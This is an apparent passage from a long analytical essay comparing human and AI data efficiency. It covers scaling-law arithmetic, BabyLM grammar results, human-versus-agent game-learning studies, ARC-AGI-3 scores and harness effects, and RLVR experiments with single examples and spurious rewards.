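Counting data in bits can reverse the comparison, so that people receive more than models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calculated that a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much visual data as a large language model has received text. He assumed that each of 2 million optic nerve fibres carries 10 bytes a second. Measurements on guinea pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second instead, and the two eyes see much the same scene, so their data should not be counted twice. With these corrections, a 12-year-old has received about 2.4 quadrillion bits of visual data. That is about 15 times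 the 160 trillion bits in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits per token.

| What counts as data | Person | Model | Who receives more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or text tokens, to age 18 | 210 million | 10–100 trillion | Model, by 50,000–500,000 times |
| All experience in tokens, to adulthood | Tens to hundreds of billions | Tens to hundreds of trillions | Model, by about 1,000 times |
| Bits from the eyes or in text, to age 12 | 2.4 quadrillion | 160 trillion | Person, by 15 times |

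The bit count overstates how much there is to learn. A child who looks at the same kitchen for an hour receives about 40 billion bits, nearly all of which repeat what was there a minute earlier. A fair comparison would also count the images and video that many frontier models train on.

Patel's main reply is that people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Vision supplies well over 90% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, so a person blind from birth receives a small fraction of the usual amount and still learns to reason and speak normally. This is good evidence that the volume of sensory data doesn't explain human learning.

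A blind child still handles objects, moves around, hears things fall and finds out what happens after pushing a cup off a table, so blind children's learning doesn't show that people could learn as well from words alone. Each sense gives access to the same world, so one can partly replace another. A text-only model has none of them. Deafblind people's learning is harder to explain if rich senses are essential, but they too have touch and movement.

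Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words, but he gives no count. The claim needs evidence, because sign languages are full languages and a child in a signing household may receive language for much of the day. Models could in principle provide a cleaner test of what vision adds, since researchers can control their input. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition in training models on small amounts of language, released a dataset of paired images and text for this purpose (*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, 2024).

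### Whether larger models would need less data

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is very large. Patel puts it at 100 trillion synapses, about 20 times the parameters of his 5-trillion-parameter frontier model, if a synapse corresponds to one parameter. To estimate how much data the extra size could save, he uses a formula from the Chinchilla paper, in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models in 2022:

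$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain for any model. The other two terms are the errors from limited model size and limited data.

Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. A fixed budget is best spent when a 1% increase in size would lower the loss as much as a 1% increase in data, which happens when

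$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size term is then β/α times the data term, and their sum is (1 + β/α)*B*/*D*^β. With unlimited parameters the size term disappears. A smaller amount of data, *D*′, gives the same loss as before if *B*/*D*′^β equals that sum, so

$$\frac{D}{D'}=\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The original constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, give a factor of 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and obtained α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which lowers the factor to 7.1. A model only 20 times larger, which would match the brain, would need about a quarter of the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that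 the original Chinchilla paper's key results hold under three ways of counting parameters.

The derivation assumes that the starting model has the best balance of size and data. Many models don't, because developers train small models on extra text so that they cost less to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, the same formula implies that unlimited size would cut the data needed by a factor of 80 to 175, depending on the constants. Much of the apparent inefficiency of small models therefore comes from their size. Size can explain less of the inefficiency of a model with trillions of parameters.

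Applying the formula to brains is also risky. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on at least 5 billion tokens. A person, by contrast, has nearly half a million synapses for every word heard by adulthood. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the formula fits worst for the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, and they left those runs out of their main estimate. But those models did unusually badly, so the poor fit is no reason to expect a brain-sized model to do unusually well. Synapses also may not correspond to parameters, and predicting web text is only a rough measure of what people learn.

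The constants also depend on how developers train. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how much a model can learn from 200 million tokens, about Patel's estimate for a childhood, when compute is unlimited. With standard settings, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one because it fitted accidental details of the small dataset. When the team raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, to as much as 30 times its usual value, larger models did steadily better. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. An ensemble of five matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times the data, and the team estimated a limit of 5.17 times with unlimited models of unlimited size.

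Multiplying 5.17 by the Chinchilla factor counts some of the benefit of size twice, yet gives only about 40, which is over 1,000 times short of a 50,000-fold gap. For size to explain the rest, brains would have to follow a much more favourable scaling curve. Gwern proposes one in *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, hypothesising that a brain resembles an extremely large network trained with very large, noisy updates. Such a network performs poorly for most of its training and memorises little, but eventually settles on a solution that generalises well. The Chinchilla formula can't refute this hypothesis because it describes one conventional way of training, but no large model has yet been trained in the proposed way to support it.

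### How much of the gap survives a fair comparison

Some researchers think most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and from choices that developers had good reasons to make. On this view, people look efficient because they approach each task with years of relevant experience, and they lose much of their advantage in games when experimenters remove familiar cues. Developers have also had little reason to use less data while text was cheap. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, earlier work found that repeating a dataset up to four times is almost as good as using new text, but new text has usually been cheaper.

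Model size matters particularly for cars because the software has to run on a small onboard computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses.

On this account, most of the remaining difference comes from people's world models, which are learned predictors of how an environment will respond to actions. A person can imagine several moves and learn from the imagined results. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 does something similar in Minecraft. It learned a simulation of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play and practised inside it until it could obtain diamonds, without playing the real game during training. In RLVR, the model learns only from rollouts in the actual environment. Adding practice in a learned simulation would reduce the real experience needed but require a great deal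 of compute.

Critics accept that it is unfair to compare 20 or 30 hours of driving practice with a car company's entire dataset, but they argue that current methods would also fail a fair test. Suppose a program spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then had 30 hours of driving practice. Critics say no known general-purpose algorithm would produce a competent driver this way. If one did, they argue, somebody would have used it, since it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. Defenders reply that the resulting model might be too large to run in a car, and they concede that some pieces, such as better world models, are missing. Both sides therefore think current training lacks something, but they disagree about whether it needs a new kind of algorithm or mostly larger versions of known ones.

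Critics and defenders also disagree about whether imagined practice counts as data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Even if a later program needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and imagined the rest, the critics would still count all the games. They also argue that people mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings when they rehearse mentally, so rehearsal replaces experience instead of adding to it. A learner driver could get thousands of hours of imagined practice from 20 hours of real driving only if the brain rehearsed much faster than real time, perhaps unconsciously. Some defenders find this plausible and the critics don't, but neither side has a measurement of how much people rehearse.

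### What models learn from a child's supply of words

The BabyLM Challenge removes one large difference between models and children by giving models about as much language as a child receives. Entrants train on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which adds Dutch and Chinese to English. The rules set no limit on compute but currently allow only ten passes through the data (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026).

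BLiMP, the usual test of grammar, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In their review, Bazin and colleagues report that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and only five percentage points higher, 86%, after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%. A model can therefore get close to human performance on common grammar with a tiny fraction of the usual training text.

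Rarer constructions are much harder for models. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first. Children learn to do this, but models trained on up to 50 million words barely beat chance on tests of question formation, and going from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently high scores across such tests still require more data than a human receives. Wilcox et al. (2025) read the first round more favourably, finding that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by mechanisms that resemble a child's.

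Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of exposure, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers originally justified unlimited repetition by arguing that people can revisit their memories, as in the earlier argument about rehearsal. Small models trained on transcripts of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia, so the type of text also matters less than one might expect. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and models learn differently. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little data, a model's behaviour depends heavily on its architecture, training method and starting weights. One design's failure is therefore weak evidence about what another could learn from the same words.

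These results make the lifetime ratio harder to interpret. For everyday grammar, the ratio is far smaller than 50,000, since models come close to human performance with about as many words as a child receives. Most of the trillions of tokens must go towards other things, including factual knowledge, mathematics and code. We can't tell from the total how efficiently a model learns any one of those subjects.

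### The cost of one more skill

Evolution, the senses and brain size mainly concern how a learner acquires its starting knowledge. RLVR begins with a pretrained model, so it is more relevant to compare how that model and an educated adult learn something new. Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that a large gap remains here too. He says a pretrained model needs 100 professors to learn another programming language, while an educated person doesn't.

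His evidence comes from companies that sell training data. Mercor and Surge advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, for lawyers to write realistic merger reviews and for consultants to produce market research. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, grading criteria and explanations of their reasoning. This shows how much expert work developers buy, which may be more than a model needs to reach an ordinary person's standard. A developer serving thousands of firms has reason to collect many experts' ways of doing a job. Students also benefit from the work of many textbook authors and examiners they never meet, and some of the hired experts act more like examiners than teachers.

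Models can, however, learn quickly from material in their context. A model that reads the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool can often use it correctly right away, much as a programmer would. Amodei told Patel that models adapt very well within contexts of up to a million tokens. Patel asked why, in that case, companies build environments to teach models to use particular programs such as Slack. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to build general ability, not to cover every skill. Unlike a person, the model has to read the documentation again in the next session unless training has changed its weights.

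Direct measurements are scarce. In one useful experiment on limited data, Kim and colleagues gave a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters further training in mathematics. Standard training on 73 billion tokens of mathematical text raised its average score on three tests from 24% to 39%. An ensemble of eight models reached 41% with only 4 billion tokens, repeated several times in each model's training. The ensemble thus reached a similar score with about 18 times less data, without a new kind of model. Even so, 4 billion tokens is about 19 times all the words in Patel's childhood, and the ensemble still failed nearly half of a set of school-level word problems. The experiment also tested learning from text, not from attempts and rewards.

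We have good counts of the attempts models make in RLVR, such as the roughly 5.3 million behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero's progress on the AIME competition, but no count of the practice people need to make the same progress. If a student needed 5,000 practice problems, the model used about 1,000 times as many attempts, and if the student needed 50,000, the ratio would be about 100. The ultrasound trainees needed a median of seven attempts, but no model has learned the same skill by RLVR. Patel's figure of 100 professors is an illustration, not a measured ratio. To measure one, researchers would have to choose a skill that is equally unfamiliar to an educated person and a pretrained model, train both to the same score on new tasks, and count the attempts each needed.

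## Experiments in which people and machines learn the same task

Video games come close to allowing a direct comparison of how much practice people and programs need to learn the same task. A person and a program can start the same unfamiliar game with the same goal, and researchers can count both players' actions from the first move. The resulting ratio describes one skill at one level of performance. Lifetime word totals can't provide this comparison because the learners end up knowing different things.

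Prior knowledge still differs, since an adult has handled objects for decades and has usually played other games. The person and the program may also perceive the game differently. A person sees a key and a door, while a program receives raw pixels, a grid of numbers or a ready-made list of objects. Instructions can also favor the person, because one sentence about the goal may save hundreds of actions, and many game-playing programs can't read it.

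### Removing what people already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's speed depends on prior knowledge. They began with a small platform game in which a robot climbs ladders and avoids fire to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 action inputs. That is about 50 a second, so the count presumably includes every frame on which a player holds down a key. Another forty people played the same game with textures that gave no hint of what anything was, and took two minutes and 6,500 inputs.

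A reinforcement learning agent needed about 4 million inputs for either version of the game, about 1,300 times as many as people needed in the first version and 600 times as many in the second. The gap was smaller in the second version because changing the pictures roughly doubled the number of inputs people needed. The game gave a reward only at the end, which is too infrequent for standard algorithms, so the team used an agent that also seeks out situations it can't yet predict.

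The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door. A new group of 120 people played each version. They knew the controls and that they should finish quickly, but not what the goal was.

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
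| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| No visual cues about objects at all | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

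People used the game's recognisable pictures to work out what it rewards. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did when plain blocks replaced the pictures. People's broader assumptions that things which stand out are worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike mattered even more. Dubey and colleagues note that infants acquire these assumptions before they can recognise particular objects or tell what those objects are for.

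The agent couldn't solve the larger game, so the team tested it on altered versions of the small one. Removing the meaning of objects, hiding them among decoys or disguising the empty space made no significant difference. But when similar things no longer looked similar, the agent needed nearly twice as many steps on average. Its convolutional network processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen, so even this agent had one useful assumption built in. The averages cover only successful runs.

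Prior knowledge explains a large part of the gap, but not all of it. Removing the visual cues made people 11 times slower, and they took about 20 minutes on average. At 3,000 inputs a minute, that is about 60,000 inputs, some 65 times fewer than the agent needed for an easier game. Those players also still knew things that the agent didn't, such as that objects fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. Turning gravity sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the original time to about three minutes. However, so many people gave up on the hardest version that the team raised the pay to keep them playing, so the 20-minute average may overstate human ability. Many players said they could finish that version only by memorising it.

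Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game with a robot and a princess, the team hid rewards in what looked like empty space. All the human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Building people's assumptions into a program

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the opposite approach and gave a program, EMPA, some of the knowledge that people bring to a game. EMPA assumes from the start that a game consists of objects, that objects of one kind behave alike, that some objects chase or flee, and that objects affect each other only on contact. It has to discover the rules of each game, which it does by writing candidate rules as short programs and rating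 them by how well they explain what has happened so far. It then deliberately brings together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch. It uses the most probable rules as a simulator to try out sequences of actions before it makes a real move.

The team compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, each with four to six levels. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, in colours that varied from player to player, so its looks gave nothing away. People learned only which keys they could use and that they should work out how each game worked. Twenty people played each game. The measure of learning efficiency was

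$$\kappa=\frac{w}{n}\times\frac{w}{s}$$

Here *w* is the number of levels the player wins, *n* is the number of levels in the game, and *s* is the number of steps the player takes. A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 5/5 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. In Bait, a game where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, the deep reinforcement learning agent DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and won no more within a million steps. Counting only the steps up to its second win, it scores 2/5 × 2/250,000, about 1,600 times lower than the first player.

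EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and did better than people on roughly two-thirds of them. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45. It typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while people and EMPA needed only a few touches. EMPA failed badly on many games when the team replaced its purposeful exploration with random moves.

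This result is the best evidence that the right assumptions can let a program learn about as fast as people do. But EMPA had two large advantages. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to find them in an image. It also wrote its candidate rules in a simplified version of the language the games were written in. The true set of rules was almost always among the candidates, although a game with ten kinds of object had over 10³⁷ of them. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might work less well where its assumptions fit less closely.

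### Two hours of Atari

General-purpose agents faced a harder version of the test because they had to learn from the screen image. In Atari 100k, an agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games. Each action lasts four frames, so this is a little under two hours of play per game. The usual measure is the human-normalised score (*A* − *R*)/(*H* − *R*), where *A* is the agent's score, *R* is the score from random play and *H* is the human score, so an agent that matches the human gets 1.

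*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human reference on both the mean and the median with only two hours of play. An earlier agent, DQN, had reached comparable averages with 500 times as much data. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the mean to 2.428 and the median to 1.286. The paper's table of results for individual games gives slightly different averages, about 2.68 and 1.23, but both are still above the human reference.

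The agents gain much of their efficiency from a world model. EfficientZero V2 learns to compress the screen into a short description of the current state and to predict the next state and reward after each action. Before it acts, it searches through simulated sequences of actions to pick the most promising action, then trains itself to choose that action directly. In robot-control tasks, the search simulates 32 states for each decision, so 100,000 real steps come with over 3 million simulated ones. A world model also learns from every frame, including the many without a reward. Some developers now add similar prediction losses when they train language-model agents.

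Imagined steps are only as accurate as the model that generates them, and small errors accumulate over a long sequence. For this reason, Wang and colleagues estimate the value of a position from recorded rewards early in training, and later use imagined rewards for older experience. A world model also can't predict a reward it has never encountered. In the game Freeway, a player scores only by getting across a busy road. According to *DyMoDreamer* (2025), an agent that moves at random will almost surely never do this within the test's budget.

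EfficientZero V2 scored below the human score on 11 of the 26 games, often by a wide margin. It scored 0 on Freeway against a human score of 29.6, 100 on Private Eye against 69,571, and 1,974 on Seaquest against 42,055. Its average was high in large part because of games such as Breakout and Demon Attack, where it scored more than 12 times the human score.

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) traces the human reference scores to professional players, whose results DeepMind published in 2015. Those players had practised the games beforehand, but nobody recorded how their scores rose with practice. The test therefore shows that an agent can reach a human level after a human amount of play, but not that it learns each game as quickly as a person does.

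Later work has improved some of these results, but gaps with human scores remain. *DyMoDreamer* reports a mean of 1.57 and a median of 0.71, both below EfficientZero V2's. The agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) scores 1,183 on Alien and 4,880 on BattleZone, compared with human reference scores of 7,128 and 37,188. *AtariBench* (2026) compared current vision-language models, which are large general models that take in images as well as text, with specialised agents that had each trained on one game. The specialised agents came first on 14 of 16 games.

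### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Language models do far better when a game pauses while they think. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, released in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on cells, but is not told the rules or the goal. Later levels add new rules or combine earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and resemblance to existing games. They kept 110 of the games private.

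ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Ten people tried each game, and a game entered the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level when they first encountered it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people solved each one, not that everyone did.

The scoring rule compares actions. If the median person who completes a level needs *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the model's score for the level is about

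$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap that allows only a little extra credit for beating the median. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count as actions. ARC Prize stops a run that uses more than five times the median on a level, so any completed level earns at least about 4%. A total below 1% therefore means that the model left nearly every level unfinished.

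When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.37% against a baseline set by the second-best of ten human players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize then changed the baseline to the median player, and the April revision of its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the best score as 0.50%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, scored 0.43% and 1.5%. Scores rose very quickly after that.

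| Model | Date of result | Harness | Score on semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, rescored in April | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider's own | 99.9% |

The last two results differ only in the harness and in how much reasoning the model did. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The harness with OpenAI's features also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison for Astra's 99.9% is 62.7%, rather than the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol that many reports use.

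With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A leading model that works out the rules of a game generally needs about as many actions as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even once they could finish the games. These results contradict the general claim that machines need far more experience than people to learn an unfamiliar game.

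The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or some $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The games are more orderly than real work. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. ARC Prize declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence.

Perception may account for some of the earlier human advantage. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as text and found that people no longer needed fewer steps than models. The text versions kept the games' logic as close to the original as possible, but they weren't exact copies because some of the puzzles are spatial. ARC Prize's paper argues that perception wasn't the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game after researchers gave it a hand-made harness. But that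 harness may have supplied strategies that the model couldn't have worked out from the grid.

### Fast learning in context, or practice on similar games

A model's weights don't change while it plays ARC-AGI-3, so everything it learns about a new game has to stay in its context, as notes, reasoning or a record of earlier moves. Astra wrote notes on each game in its own compact shorthand, recording object positions, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. When it could run code, it wrote small programs to simulate the game and search for solutions. Like EMPA, it built world models, but no one gave it a language for describing games. *Schema* (2026) builds agents around the same idea, using programs to model each game.

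Performance depends heavily on this record, as a comparison of harnesses shows. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", whereas in the standard harness it reached only 62.7% at the highest setting. Keeping information between turns mattered more than thinking longer on each turn. OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an older model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it kept its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%. That would be a nearly fivefold rise rather than the threefold rise OpenAI reported, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

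Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights over millions of attempts, which enables the model to work out a new game within a single session. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience within that session, and it likewise excludes a person's earlier experience. It can therefore show that a trained model uses experience efficiently, but not that RLVR does.

The training may have included many similar games, which suit RLVR well and cost little to run. ARC Prize believes that models were trained on many puzzles like the static grid puzzles in its two earlier benchmarks. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. While solving one of ARC Prize's puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard numbering of colours, although the prompt didn't mention it. This is good evidence that the model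 had seen such puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

The evidence is thinner for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Anthropic hasn't explained the model's gain, which ARC Prize credits to better logical reasoning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre. This is one small test of one model, though, and it isn't evidence about Astra.

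Memorised solutions can't explain the results, because ARC Prize kept the scored games private and designed them to be unlike the public ones. Practice on similar games could at most have taught a way of approaching them, such as trying each control, noting what changes and guessing the goal. People also learn such habits from other games. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public games, and compared 144 successful attempts with records of language-model agents. People drew analogies with things outside the game in 26% of their attempts, and one player took an object for a teleport pipe from Super Mario. The agents drew such analogies in 22% of their successful attempts.

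People recognised 4% of rules before seeing them in action, while the language-model agents did so for 7% to 11%. The agents could have had better general expectations, or they could have practised on similar games. We can't tell which from their lead over people, because the games were public. Judging by their reports, people and agents also seem to represent what they find differently. Half of the human attempts included a rough description that left out details, such as saying that an enemy "follows" the player, compared with 14% of the agents' successful attempts. The agents were more likely to give exact distances and coordinates. However, Liu and colleagues used a language model to label most of these records, and what people say aloud isn't fully comparable with what a model writes.

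In-context learning and practice on similar games are therefore compatible explanations, and the disagreement is about how broadly the learned habits apply. Experiments with agents trained across many generated worlds provide evidence on this, but it would also help to run a test closer to Dubey and colleagues', such as the one Liu and colleagues propose, with games whose rules contradict familiar expectations. A slowdown in models would prove little by itself, since people also slow down when their expectations fail. But if models slowed down much more than people, practice on similar games would become the more likely explanation for their present speed.

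## Training experiments: how few tasks suffice, and what richer feedback adds

A small language model can double its score on a maths test by practising a single problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one geometry problem. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six maths benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave nearly the same scores, 73.6% and 35.9%. If one problem can replace 1,209, RLVR does not seem to need enormous amounts of practice.

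### One problem, two million attempts

The model made as many attempts per step when training on a single problem as when training on many. Each step used 128 prompts with eight rollouts each. To train on one problem, the team filled the batch with 128 copies of it, so the model attempted it 1,024 times per step. The table gives each run's best MATH500 score and the number of rollouts it took to reach it.

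| Training set | Problems | Steps | Rollouts | Attempts per problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 36.0% |
| One number theory problem | 1 | 20 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 64.0% |
| One algebra problem | 1 | 1,860 | 1.9 million | 1.9 million | 74.0% |
| The algebra and geometry problems | 2 | 2,000 | 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 76.0% |
| Subset of a larger collection | 1,209 | 1,160 | 1.2 million | 980 | 75.2% |
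| MATH training set | 7,500 | 1,160 | 1.2 million | 160 | 75.4% |

The algebra run needed 60% more rollouts than the run on 1,209 problems and ended with a slightly lower score. It also made nearly 15,000 weight updates, at eight per step. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score slightly inflates every trained model's result.

The algebra problem is to find the wind speed that exerts a certain pressure on a sail. The base model could nearly always do the key steps, and 58% of its sampled answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The dataset's reference answer was 12.8, so the training rewarded a slightly wrong answer to a problem the model could already solve, and can hardly have taught it much algebra.

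Accuracy on the practice problem approached 100% within 100 steps, yet test scores continued to rise. When the model trained on the geometry problem, its average over the six benchmarks rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Some learning signal remains even at a 99% pass rate, because about ten of the 128 groups still contain a failure. The team also added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varying its choice of tokens; without it, scores improved little after step 150. Late in training, the model surrounded its solution to the sail problem with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

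Much of the gain didn't depend on rewarding correct answers. When Wang and colleagues changed the reference answer to 929725, which the model had no realistic chance of giving, its MATH500 score still rose to 64.4%. Training with the entropy bonus alone raised it to 63.4%. One reason is that the base model often failed before it got to the mathematics. On one test problem, it repeated a meaningless fragment and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues found that correcting the format of answers explains much of the improvement from training on some single problems, and a similarly large part of the improvement from training on the full set. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a paper claiming better reasoning should at least show that its trained model beats the base model with a good prompt.

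Other models gained less. Training on one problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 40.8% to 45.8%, although training on all 1,209 raised it only to 43.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen maths problem also improves scores in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects works better still. One problem can hardly contain the chemistry needed for a chemistry test, so the model must have learned it before this training.

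### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

The leading interpretation is that such training brings out abilities the base model acquired in pretraining. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how far this goes in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with each of several progressively worse rewards and measuring the gain on MATH500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
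|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so most of this model's gain can't have come from learning which answers were right. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code, which it had no means of running. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, and got 60.9% of problems right when it did and 28.0% when it didn't. After training with any of the spurious rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its solutions.

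In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues explain that random rewards can strengthen a model's habits through clipping, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. With the common limit of 20%, a token with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the benefit, while one with a 90% chance can rise to 100%, an increase of only 11%. Random rewards raise and lower probabilities equally on average, but clipping favours what the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's output is.

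Memorised test problems may also have contributed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to data contamination, meaning that benchmark problems appeared in the pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes the training as switching the model from reasoning to recall. Shao and colleagues' results give this some support. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate all the models' training text, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. But AIME is also much harder than MATH500, so smaller gains would be expected there anyway.

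The results differed sharply between model families. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo models, which have different pretraining data, barely improved or got worse with spurious rewards. Training on one problem also failed for most models outside the Qwen family, so Wang and colleagues' result for Llama is somewhat unusual. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two types of task, and argues that the result depends on how well the task suits what the model can already do.

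Many claims about how little data RLVR needs are based on Qwen models doing maths. Such a model may need a million attempts, or only 20,000 as with the number theory problem, to settle on a better way of presenting knowledge it already has. We can't infer from either number how much practice it would need to learn something new.

### What the base model can do with more attempts

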